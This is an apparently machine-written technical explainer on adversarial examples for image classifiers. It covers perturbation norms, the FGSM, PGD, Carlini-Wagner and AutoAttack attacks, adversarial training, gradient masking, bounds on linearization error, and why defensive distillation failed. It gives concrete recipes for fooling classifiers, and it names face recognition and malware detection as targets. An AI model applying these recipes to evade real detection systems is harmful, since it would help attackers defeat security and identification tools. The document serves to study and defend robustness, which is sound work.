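# Robustness to infinitesimal and to finite-size input perturbations

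## Adversarial examples, perturbation size and input gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial examples matter wherever someone has a motive to fool a model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2018) cites face recognition and malware detection as cases.

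Many defences and measures of robustness concern how a model responds to infinitesimal changes in its input, because calculus makes that response easy to compute. But an attacker changes the input by a finite amount, and a defence can make a model robust to one kind of change without making it robust to the other. A model has infinitesimal robustness at an input if its loss or score changes slowly at that input. It has finite-size robustness if its prediction stays correct for every change up to a stated size ε > 0.

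### One classifier and one altered image

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a neural network that classifies these images receives a list x of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The network returns one score per class, z₁ to z₁₀, and predicts the class with the highest score.

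Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which turns the scores zᵢ into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and then takes L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

A prediction is wrong when the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, falls below zero. Loss and margin usually move in opposite directions, but the loss does not always determine whether the prediction is correct. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, since the correct class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the prediction can be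 either correct or wrong.

Probably the best-known adversarial example is the panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the input values up or down by 0.007, which on that network's input scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. That left at most 0.7% of the probability for the panda class, so the loss rose from 0.55 to about 5 or more, and the margin fell from a positive value to about −5 or lower.

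### The size of a change

Write the change as δ, so that the altered input is x + δ. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²). Whoever tests a model picks a norm and a perturbation size ε, and the attacker may then use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that keeps the pixel values legal. The points within reach form the ball of radius ε around x. (Under ℓ∞ this "ball" is a box.)

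A common ℓ∞ perturbation size for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8, or about 3.1% of the range. Papers write this size as 8/255, 0.031 or 8.

Perturbation sizes measured in different norms are not directly comparable. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) notes that, for a fixed change per pixel, the ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A δ that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 therefore has an ℓ2 length of 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 would let the attacker move one colour value by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3/255. Neither norm matches human perception well, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defends them for making the attacker's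 power explicit and reproducible.

The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on it. The model is robust at size ε on that input if this distance is greater than ε. True robustness at size ε implies robustness at every smaller size, because the changes allowed at a smaller size are also allowed at ε. It implies nothing about larger sizes. For example, a network that is correct everywhere within 8/255 of an image may have its nearest error at 9/255 or at 90/255.

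The usual measure of robustness over a whole test set is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated maximum perturbation size ε. An attack may miss some adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because an adversarial example of size 4/255 still counts when ε is 8/255. If a plot shows robust accuracy rising with ε, the attack has missed some adversarial examples at the larger sizes.

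### The input gradient and the attacks that use it

An attacker needs a direction to find a harmful δ. The input gradient ∇ₓL is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the loss changes when only the i-th value increases. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, can also compute the input gradient by holding the weights fixed and treating the image as the variable.

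For a small enough δ, the loss changes by roughly the inner product of ∇ₓL and δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the largest value of that product is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The attacker reaches it by moving each input value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the largest value is ε‖∇ₓL‖₂, which the attacker reaches by moving a distance ε along the gradient.

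A faint change can move the margin a lot because that sum runs over thousands of inputs. Suppose the margin is a linear function of the image with 3,072 weights, each of magnitude 0.01, and starts at 0.5. Moving every value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by 30.72ε, so the margin reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.016, about 4/255. If each value moved in a random direction instead, a change of the same ℓ∞ size would typically move the margin by about 0.009, because the contributions mostly cancel. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a logistic regression (a linear classifier) that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% by moving each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that lowered the margin.

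FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is this recipe applied to any differentiable model:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and takes one full-size step. It finds the worst point in the perturbation ball exactly for a linear model such as logistic regression, but not in general. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method is designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works.

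PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the ball around the original image, which for ℓ∞ just means clipping each value to within ε of where it started. Attackers usually begin from a random point in the ball and may repeat the run from several. (The name says descent, though the attack climbs the loss.)

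The extra steps lower the measured robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Only the attack differed between these three figures, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is reported with it.

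They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. The evidence came from a handful of images from two datasets, and it does not show whether PGD works as well on other people's defences.

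Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and assembled AutoAttack as a standard test. AutoAttack consists of two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a different loss, plus FAB and Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Researchers still rely on AutoAttack, and *Less is more* (2025) examines which of its components make it effective.

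### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, asks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to an image, given the current weights. The trainer adjusts the weights to minimize that loss, which is the outer minimum. If the true inner maximum is below 0.69 for some image, every point in the ball around that image gets the correct label, by the same arithmetic as before.

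In practice, researchers only approximate the inner maximum. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, and then updated the weights as if the attacked images were the training data. They justify this update with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the worst-case δ is the right one for the outer problem when the loss is smooth enough. Their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. Training against k-step PGD takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. Using a single FGSM step instead is much faster, but networks trained that way can have no resistance to PGD.

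The ε in the formula is chosen before training. When the same researchers attacked their trained networks with perturbations smaller than the training ε, accuracy was equal to or higher than at the training ε, as it must be for a model that is truly robust at the larger size.

### When an attack fails

When an attack finds no adversarial examples, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. A common cause of poor search is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the model's gradients are useless for finding them. Croce and Hein describe a published CIFAR-10 defence in which the probability of the predicted class was so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounded to zero in almost every entry, so 100 steps of PGD had no useful gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes no prediction, since the highest score stays the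 highest, but it restored the gradients. PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. One sign of masking is that a model resists attacks built from its own gradients better than attacks made without access to them. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this pattern for models trained on FGSM examples.

A certificate is a proof, exact or with a stated probability, that no change within a given radius alters the prediction, and it does not require a search for adversarial examples. Showing that the margin stays above zero throughout the ball is one way to obtain it. A successful attack of size ε gives an upper bound of ε on the adversarial distance, while a certificate gives a lower bound, and the two bounds are often far apart. Certificates tend to be conservative, as Zhao notes, so a failure to certify 8/255 does not mean that an adversarial example of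 that size exists.

None of this is necessary for a linear classifier. Its adversarial distance under an ℓ∞ limit is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which in the illustration above was 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.016. The weights are the gradient of the margin and are the same everywhere, so the margin and its gradient at the input give the exact distance to the nearest error.

A deep network's gradient varies with the input, so an estimate of the loss based on the gradient at x is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that for finite perturbations the terms this estimate omits may dominate, although their experiments suggested that in practice they mostly do not. Whether a small gradient at an image gives any protection against perturbations of size 8/255 therefore depends on how the network behaves elsewhere within that distance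 of the image.

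## Why a small gradient does not limit the change over a finite distance

A small gradient at an image does not establish robustness to perturbations of size 8/255 without a limit on how much the gradient changes over that distance.

### Every correct prediction survives a small enough change

Infinitesimal robustness is trivial for the prediction, as opposed to the loss. The scores of a neural network are continuous functions of its input, and so is the margin. If the margin at some image is 0.3, it stays above zero throughout a ball of positive, though possibly tiny, radius around that image. This is true of every correctly classified input that is not on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, even for networks that nobody has tried to defend.

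Robust accuracy therefore tends to clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, as ε goes to 0. In a finite test set, the two are equal for any ε below the smallest adversarial distance among the correctly classified images. A whole distribution of inputs may have no smallest distance, but the limit is the same. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, write the error under attack at radius r as the ordinary error plus the probability that the classifier gets an input right but changes its label somewhere within r. As r goes to 0, this added term shrinks to the probability that a correctly classified input lies exactly on the decision boundary, which is normally zero.

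*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends that evaluations report the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy because robust and ordinary error are equal at ε = 0 (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2019), so its starting point is not evidence of robustness. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), Finlay and Oberman trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 95.6% of clean test images correctly, but its accuracy under attack was 29.2% at ε = 2/255 and 1.1% at ε = 8/255.

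How steeply the curve falls at first does matter, but that depends on how much of the data lies close to the boundary. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, study two-class problems, where the error under attack equals the ordinary error plus ε times a "perimeter". This perimeter is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and lie within ε of the boundary, divided by ε. They prove that as ε goes to 0, the perimeter converges, in a sense suited to minimization problems, to the size of the boundary weighted by the density of the data there. The fall can also be steeper than proportional to ε. Zhang and colleagues show that for some families of distributions, even with the best possible classifier, the error added by the attack shrinks only like a fractional power of the radius, such as ε to the power 0.75.

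None of this can be determined from the gradient at one image. For a single input, infinitesimal robustness describes only the slope of the loss or of the margin at that input.

### The first-order estimate and what it drops

If the loss is differentiable at x, then for any change δ

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ⟨∇ₓL(x), δ⟩ + R(δ)

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and R(δ) is the linearization error. Dropping R(δ) and letting the attacker choose the worst δ of size at most ε gives the first-order estimate:

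increase in loss ≈ ε ‖∇ₓL(x)‖*

The star denotes the dual norm, which is the largest inner product of a vector with any δ of norm 1. The dual norm extends the earlier results for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 to other norms. If the attack is limited in ℓp norm, the relevant norm of the gradient is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Substituting this estimate into the formula for adversarial training turns the worst-case loss into the ordinary loss plus ε times the gradient norm, which is one reason to train with gradient penalties. Bungert and Stinson note that the results connecting the two objectives hold only asymptotically, for very small ε. Those results do not establish that minimizing the two objectives produces similar networks.

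Differentiability guarantees only one thing about R(δ), which is that R(δ)/‖δ‖ goes to 0 as δ does. It sets no limit on R(δ) at 8/255 or at any other particular size. To see what R(δ) contains, follow the straight line from x to x + δ. The total change in the loss is the sum of the slopes along that line, so

R(δ) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇ₓL(x + sδ) − ∇ₓL(x), δ⟩ ds

The error of the linear estimate is zero if the gradient stays constant along the line, and large if the gradient grows in that direction. The size of the gradient at x does not limit this error, so a proof about finite distances has to control the gradient over a region. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the gradient changes little anywhere in a ball around the input.

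Suppose the second derivative of the loss along any direction is at most C within the ball. Then R(δ) is at most ½Cε², and the loss rises by at most

εG + ½Cε²

where G is the dual norm of the gradient at x. The two terms are equal at ε = 2G/C. Beyond that size the quadratic term is the larger one. A defence that halves G and leaves C alone also halves the distance at which this happens, so the gradient becomes a worse guide to finite perturbations as it gets smaller.

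Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients explained most of the vulnerability they measured, but they used attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. An attack of 8/255 is roughly six times larger. If the linearization error grows quadratically with attack size and is a tenth of the first-order term at 1.3/255, it is about six tenths of the first-order term at 8/255. Their results are good evidence for the first-order estimate at the sizes they tested, but its error could be substantial at 8/255.

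### A bound that includes the linearization error

Finlay and Oberman turn this reasoning into a lower bound on adversarial distance. They use the loss

ℓ(x) = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so the prediction becomes wrong when ℓ reaches the threshold ℓ₀ = 0. They then define

ω(ε) = sup over all x and all ‖v‖ ≤ ε of [ ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − ⟨∇ℓ(x), v⟩ ]

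They call ω(ε) the modulus of continuity. It is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction, over every input and every perturbation up to size ε. After any change of that size, the loss is at most

ℓ(x) + ε ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε)

If this is still below ℓ₀, the prediction is still correct. Rearranged, the adversarial distance is at least ε whenever

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* ≥ ε

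This bound gives three conditions that are together sufficient for robustness: a large loss gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x), a small gradient and a small linearization error ω(ε). The loss gap must cover the sum of ω(ε) and ε times the gradient norm. If the gap is 1 and ω(8/255) = 1.2, the bound does not guarantee robustness at ε = 8/255, even if the gradient is zero.

A small gradient norm reported without the corresponding gap is not evidence of robustness. Dividing every score by 10 divides the gradient of ℓ, the gap and ω(ε) by 10, so the adversarial examples stay the same.

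The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because ω(ε) is a worst case over all inputs, including those far from the image in question. The bound also adds the worst linear increase to the worst linearization error, although the two may occur in different directions.

### Why ω(ε) is rarely known

Computing ω(ε) exactly means maximizing a complicated function over every input and every perturbation in the ball. Even for one CIFAR-10 image, the search is over 3,072 dimensions, and the function can have many local maxima. An attacker faces nearly the same problem. The attack maximizes ℓ(x + v), while computing the linearization error means maximizing ℓ(x + v) minus a linear function of v, which is generally no easier. If ω(ε) were easy to find, the worst attack would usually be easy to find too, and reasoning from gradients would be unnecessary.

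Finlay and Oberman accept that ω(ε) can only be estimated on all but the simplest networks. They record the largest linearization errors over batches of data and fit an extreme-value distribution to them to estimate how large the error could be on data outside the sample. If the estimate is too low, the bound is invalid. This happened for one CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty, where the estimated upper bound on the error rate at 2/255 was 19.4% but the attacks achieved 24.9%. The estimate can also be too pessimistic to be useful. For the undefended network, the upper bound at 2/255 was 100%, while the attacks reached 70.8%.

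### A worked example with curvature

The following numbers are invented, but they show how far the slope can mislead. Consider one image and the most harmful direction in which an attacker can move it. Let t be the size of the move, with the full pixel range equal to 1, and suppose the margin is

m(t) = 1 − 10t − 1000t²

The slope at the image is −10. Using the slope alone, the margin reaches zero at t = 1/10, which is 25.5/255. That is more than three times the usual test size of 8/255, so a measure based on the gradient would rate this image as very safe. The true distance is the positive solution of 1000t² + 10t − 1 = 0:

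t = (−10 + √4100) / 2000 ≈ 0.0270, or about 6.9/255

An attack of 8/255 therefore succeeds. The table compares the linear prediction with the true margin at several sizes.

| Size of move | Lost to the slope | Lost to the quadratic term | Margin predicted from the slope | True margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 2.55/255 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4/255 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
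| 8/255 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.30 |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, the linear prediction is close enough that an experiment would probably not reveal a problem. The linear and quadratic terms contribute equally at 2.55/255, and by 8/255 the quadratic term is about three times as large.

Suppose a defence reduces the gradient at the image to exactly zero, so that the margin is 1 − 1000t². The image is now perfectly robust by the infinitesimal measure, but the adversarial distance has grown by only 17%, from 6.9/255 to 8.1/255. Keeping the original slope and halving the quadratic coefficient instead moves the nearest error to 9.1/255. In this example, halving the curvature increases the adversarial distance more than eliminating the gradient does, which is why some defences try to reduce curvature directly.

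Ranking two networks by their gradients can also put them in the wrong order of robustness. A network with a margin of 1 − 20t has twice the slope of the other network and no curvature, but its nearest error is almost twice as far away, at 12.75/255.

Finlay and Oberman's bound happens to be exact for the curved margin. The linearization error is 1000ε² wherever the attacker starts, so ω(ε) = 1000ε², and the bound gives 6.9/255. (For smooth losses they write ω(ε) = Cε², with C the largest second derivative, where Taylor's theorem gives half of that. With C = 2000, their formula gives 5.1/255, which is still a valid lower bound.)

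A related formula depends on the gradient and the curvature at the image. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, quote a lemma from earlier work on curvature in which the ℓ2 adversarial distance is at least

(G/H) · (√(1 + 2Hξ/G²) − 1)

Here G is the length of the gradient, H is the size of the largest second derivative and ξ is the loss gap. With G = 10, H = 2000 and ξ = 1, the formula again gives 0.0270. It approaches ξ/G as the curvature goes to zero and √(2ξ/H) as the gradient goes to zero, so the result is finite even when the gradient is zero. But the lemma treats the loss as exactly quadratic around the image, so it ignores all terms above second order.

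Those higher-order terms matter for cross-entropy, which is curved even when the margin is linear. Take a two-class network whose margin falls at a constant rate of 100 in the worst direction, and an image whose correct class has probability p = 0.999. The margin is log(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.069, or about 17.6/255. By Guo and colleagues' formula, the gradient of the cross-entropy is 1 − p times the rate at which the margin falls, so the network's high confidence makes the gradient only 0.1. The loss has to rise by about 0.69 to reach log 2, the threshold for two classes. The first-order estimate of the distance is therefore 6.9 times the whole pixel range, which is a hundred times too large. Including the second-order term gives 0.36, still about five times too large.

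### ReLU networks and sudden changes of slope

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative (off) and output the input unchanged when it is positive (on). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the scores are a linear function of the image. Guo and colleagues describe the regions of input space in which no unit switches as polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. The gradient of the scores is constant inside each polytope and jumps at its faces.

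Suppose the margin is 1 at the image and stays at 1 until the attacker has moved 3/255. A unit then switches on, and the margin falls at a rate of 100 per unit of t. It reaches zero after a further 0.01, or 2.55/255, so the nearest error is at 5.55/255. The slope and all higher derivatives of the margin are zero at the image, so a Taylor expansion of any order there gives a constant margin. Measuring the curvature at the image therefore does not reveal the danger, although it did in the smooth example.

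Simple attacks can also fail in this flat region. FGSM follows the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so it does not move the image. PGD with a random start may fail too. Suppose the harmful direction is one pattern of signs across all 3,072 values, and the margin depends only on how far the image moves along it. A random start within 8/255 typically moves the image along this pattern by less than 0.1/255, because most of the random changes cancel. PGD then starts in the flat region and stays there, although an adversarial example exists at 5.55/255. Finlay and Oberman warn of this failure in ReLU networks, where the loss can rise rapidly after a very small perturbation even though the local gradient is small.

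Their bound holds in this example but is conservative. Because ω(ε) is the worst case over all inputs, it includes inputs right next to the change of slope, where the linearization error is 100ε. Setting 1 − 100ε = 0 gives a guaranteed distance of 2.55/255, less than half the true one. A worst-case error that grows linearly with ε is typical of functions with kinks. At any input off a kink, the error is zero for small enough perturbations, but the worst case over all inputs shrinks no faster than the first-order term.

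### How often the gradient misleads in practice

These examples prove that a network can have a small or zero gradient and still make an error within 8/255, but not that training tends to produce such networks. The coefficient of 1000 and the kink at 3/255 were chosen for illustration, and a trained network might have much gentler curvature.

A large gradient also does not guarantee an error at a finite distance. If the margin along the worst direction is 1 − 50t + 1000t², linear extrapolation from t = 0 gives an error at t = 5.1/255, but the margin never falls below 0.375. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) calls a small gradient norm a necessary condition for adversarial robustness. This is true if robustness means stability of the loss under infinitesimal changes, but a prediction can stay correct after a finite change despite a large gradient at the starting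 point.

The size of the linearization error in real networks seems to depend heavily on how the network was trained. In their appendix, Finlay and Oberman report the average gradient norm and the estimated ω(ε) for several CIFAR-10 networks, measured in the ℓ2 norm. At ε = 0.5, the undefended network had an average first-order term of about 1.5 and an estimated ω(ε) of 1.80. A network adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm had an average first-order term of 0.20 and an estimated ω(ε) of 0.02. The comparison is rough because it compares an average gradient with an estimate of the worst linearization error, and that estimate can be too low. Still, the adversarially trained network appears to have been much closer to linear than the undefended one, as does a network trained with a strong gradient penalty, whose estimated ω(ε) was also 0.02.

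There is also evidence that reducing gradients on ordinary images can give considerable robustness to finite-size perturbations. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that a network trained with a gradient penalty and no adversarial examples came within 5% of the state of the art in adversarial robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A penalty at the training images does not constrain the gradient between them and their adversarial examples, so the robustness must come partly from how the network generalizes. Testing for robustness at the intended ε therefore requires attacks of that size, at least one of which should not depend on the local gradient. Finlay and Oberman ran PGD alongside three other attacks, one of them gradient-free. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other attacks found a closer one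 for a significant share.

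## Defensive distillation: vanishing gradients and an unmoved boundary

Defensive distillation is a training method that shrinks a classifier's input gradients by many orders of magnitude but hardly moves its decision boundary. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. Less than a year later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* described an attack that succeeded on distilled networks every time.

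### Training at a high temperature, testing at T = 1

Distillation adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax, which is the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a large T makes them more nearly equal without changing which class comes first. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the usual labels with a high T, such as 100.
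2. Run it on the training images at the same T and record the probabilities it gives for each image. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images and at the same T, using the soft labels.
4. Set T to 1 and use the second network.

Earlier researchers had used distillation to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept the size the same because they wanted a smoother classifier. A soft label might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, while the usual label pushes the network towards complete certainty. They also worked out how the probabilities respond to an input value xⱼ:

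∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For fixed scores, a higher temperature T gives smaller derivatives. But this applies to a network running at the high temperature, and step 4 sets T back to 1, which removes the factor 1/T. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" argues that the weights would retain the low sensitivity, since setting T to 1 changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes. The paper describes this as an intuition that needs further analysis.

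### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their attack used the derivatives of the network's outputs to find the input values that most increased the output for a chosen wrong class, then set those values to an extreme. It could alter at most 112 values per image. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

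Without distillation, 95.89% of attack attempts succeeded on MNIST and 87.89% on CIFAR-10. Distillation lowered these rates to 24.67% and 67% at temperature T = 5, and to 0.45% and 5.11% at T = 100. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature.

Distillation also shrank the gradients. On CIFAR-10, distilling at T = 100 raised the number of test images with an average gradient amplitude below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so these gradients had lost some or all of their digits.

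They defined robustness as the average adversarial distance, which is a finite-size measure, but estimated it with the same attack. By this estimate, the share of input values that an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to about 14% on MNIST and from 0.39% to about 2.6% on CIFAR-10. An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so the estimate could have risen because the boundary was further away or because the attack had become worse at finding it. They warned that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains a network only very near its training examples and does not solve the problem.

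Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, added that distilled networks also resisted FGSM.

### Why the loss goes flat and the boundary stays

During training, the softmax divides the scores by T, and the network compensates by learning scores about T times larger. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. At test time, the softmax no longer divides by T but the scores are still large, so the network assigns almost all the probability to one class.

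An example with one input value x and two classes shows the effect when the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by Tx. The prediction is correct for x > 0 and wrong for x < 0, so the boundary is at x = 0 for every T. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−Tx)), and the size of its gradient is T / (1 + exp(Tx)). The table gives the values at x = 1. The predicted distance is how far x would have to move for the loss to reach log 2, its value at the boundary, if the gradient stayed constant.

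| T | Loss | Size of gradient | Predicted distance to boundary | True distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,500 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴² | 1.9 × 10⁴¹ | 1 |

At T = 100, the loss is only 0.007 at x = 0.05, then climbs to 0.69 over the last twentieth of the way to the boundary, where the gradient is 50. A linear approximation at x = 1 misses practically the whole increase, so the gradient at that point gives no useful information about the distance to the boundary. The margin is linear here, so dividing it by its slope still gives the true distance of 1 at every temperature.

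Gradients also vanish to some degree in ordinary networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the average gradient of an objective based on cross-entropy was 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would not stop it. Rounding can stop it, because in 32-bit arithmetic any probability p within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 becomes exactly 1. In the example this happens from T = 18 upwards, and a program that computes the gradient from 1 − p then gets zero.

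### Attacks that use the scores

Carlini and Wagner first repaired the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, mainly by dividing the scores by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients. At T = 100 on MNIST, the repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. They note that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

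They then built a new attack, which has since become a standard one. For a chosen wrong class t, its ℓ2 version minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, the second term is positive until class t has the highest score and zero after that. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack searches for a value that gives a small successful change. Because f uses the scores directly, rounding the probabilities to 0 and 1 does not affect it. The researchers made separate versions for the ℓ∞ norm and for ℓ0, the number of changed pixels.

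All three versions of the attack succeeded on 100% of the images, with or without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change to the image when the attacker picks the wrong class at random.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

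The researchers concluded that distillation "added almost no value". This seems right for MNIST, where the distances grew by 25% at most, but less so for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances grew by about 80%. The boundary may have moved somewhat, or the attack may have worked less well on the distilled network. The average ℓ∞ change was still only 0.023, or about 5.9/255, so a typical image had an adversarial example within 8/255. This gain is small given that distillation had reduced gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

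The researchers also found direct evidence that raising the temperature did not help. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures T from 1 to 100. The older attack succeeded less often as T rose, as in the original paper, but the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the new attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with T.

They also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, setting κ above zero so that this network misclassified them with high confidence, and then tested them on the distilled network. At κ = 40, all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

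FGSM still failed on distilled networks even after the researchers divided the scores by T, and they could not explain why. Rounding therefore does not fully account for the resistance to FGSM, but the other attacks found adversarial examples nearby.

### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, also wanted small derivatives. Penalizing the derivatives of the outputs directly seemed to require too much computation for large networks, so they penalized each unit for being far from a flat part of its activation function. A sigmoid unit, whose output runs from 0 to 1, is flat near both ends, and the penalty pushes it towards one of them, where a small change in its input barely affects its output. Nayebi and Ganguli took the idea from nerve cells, whose branches can behave like switches.

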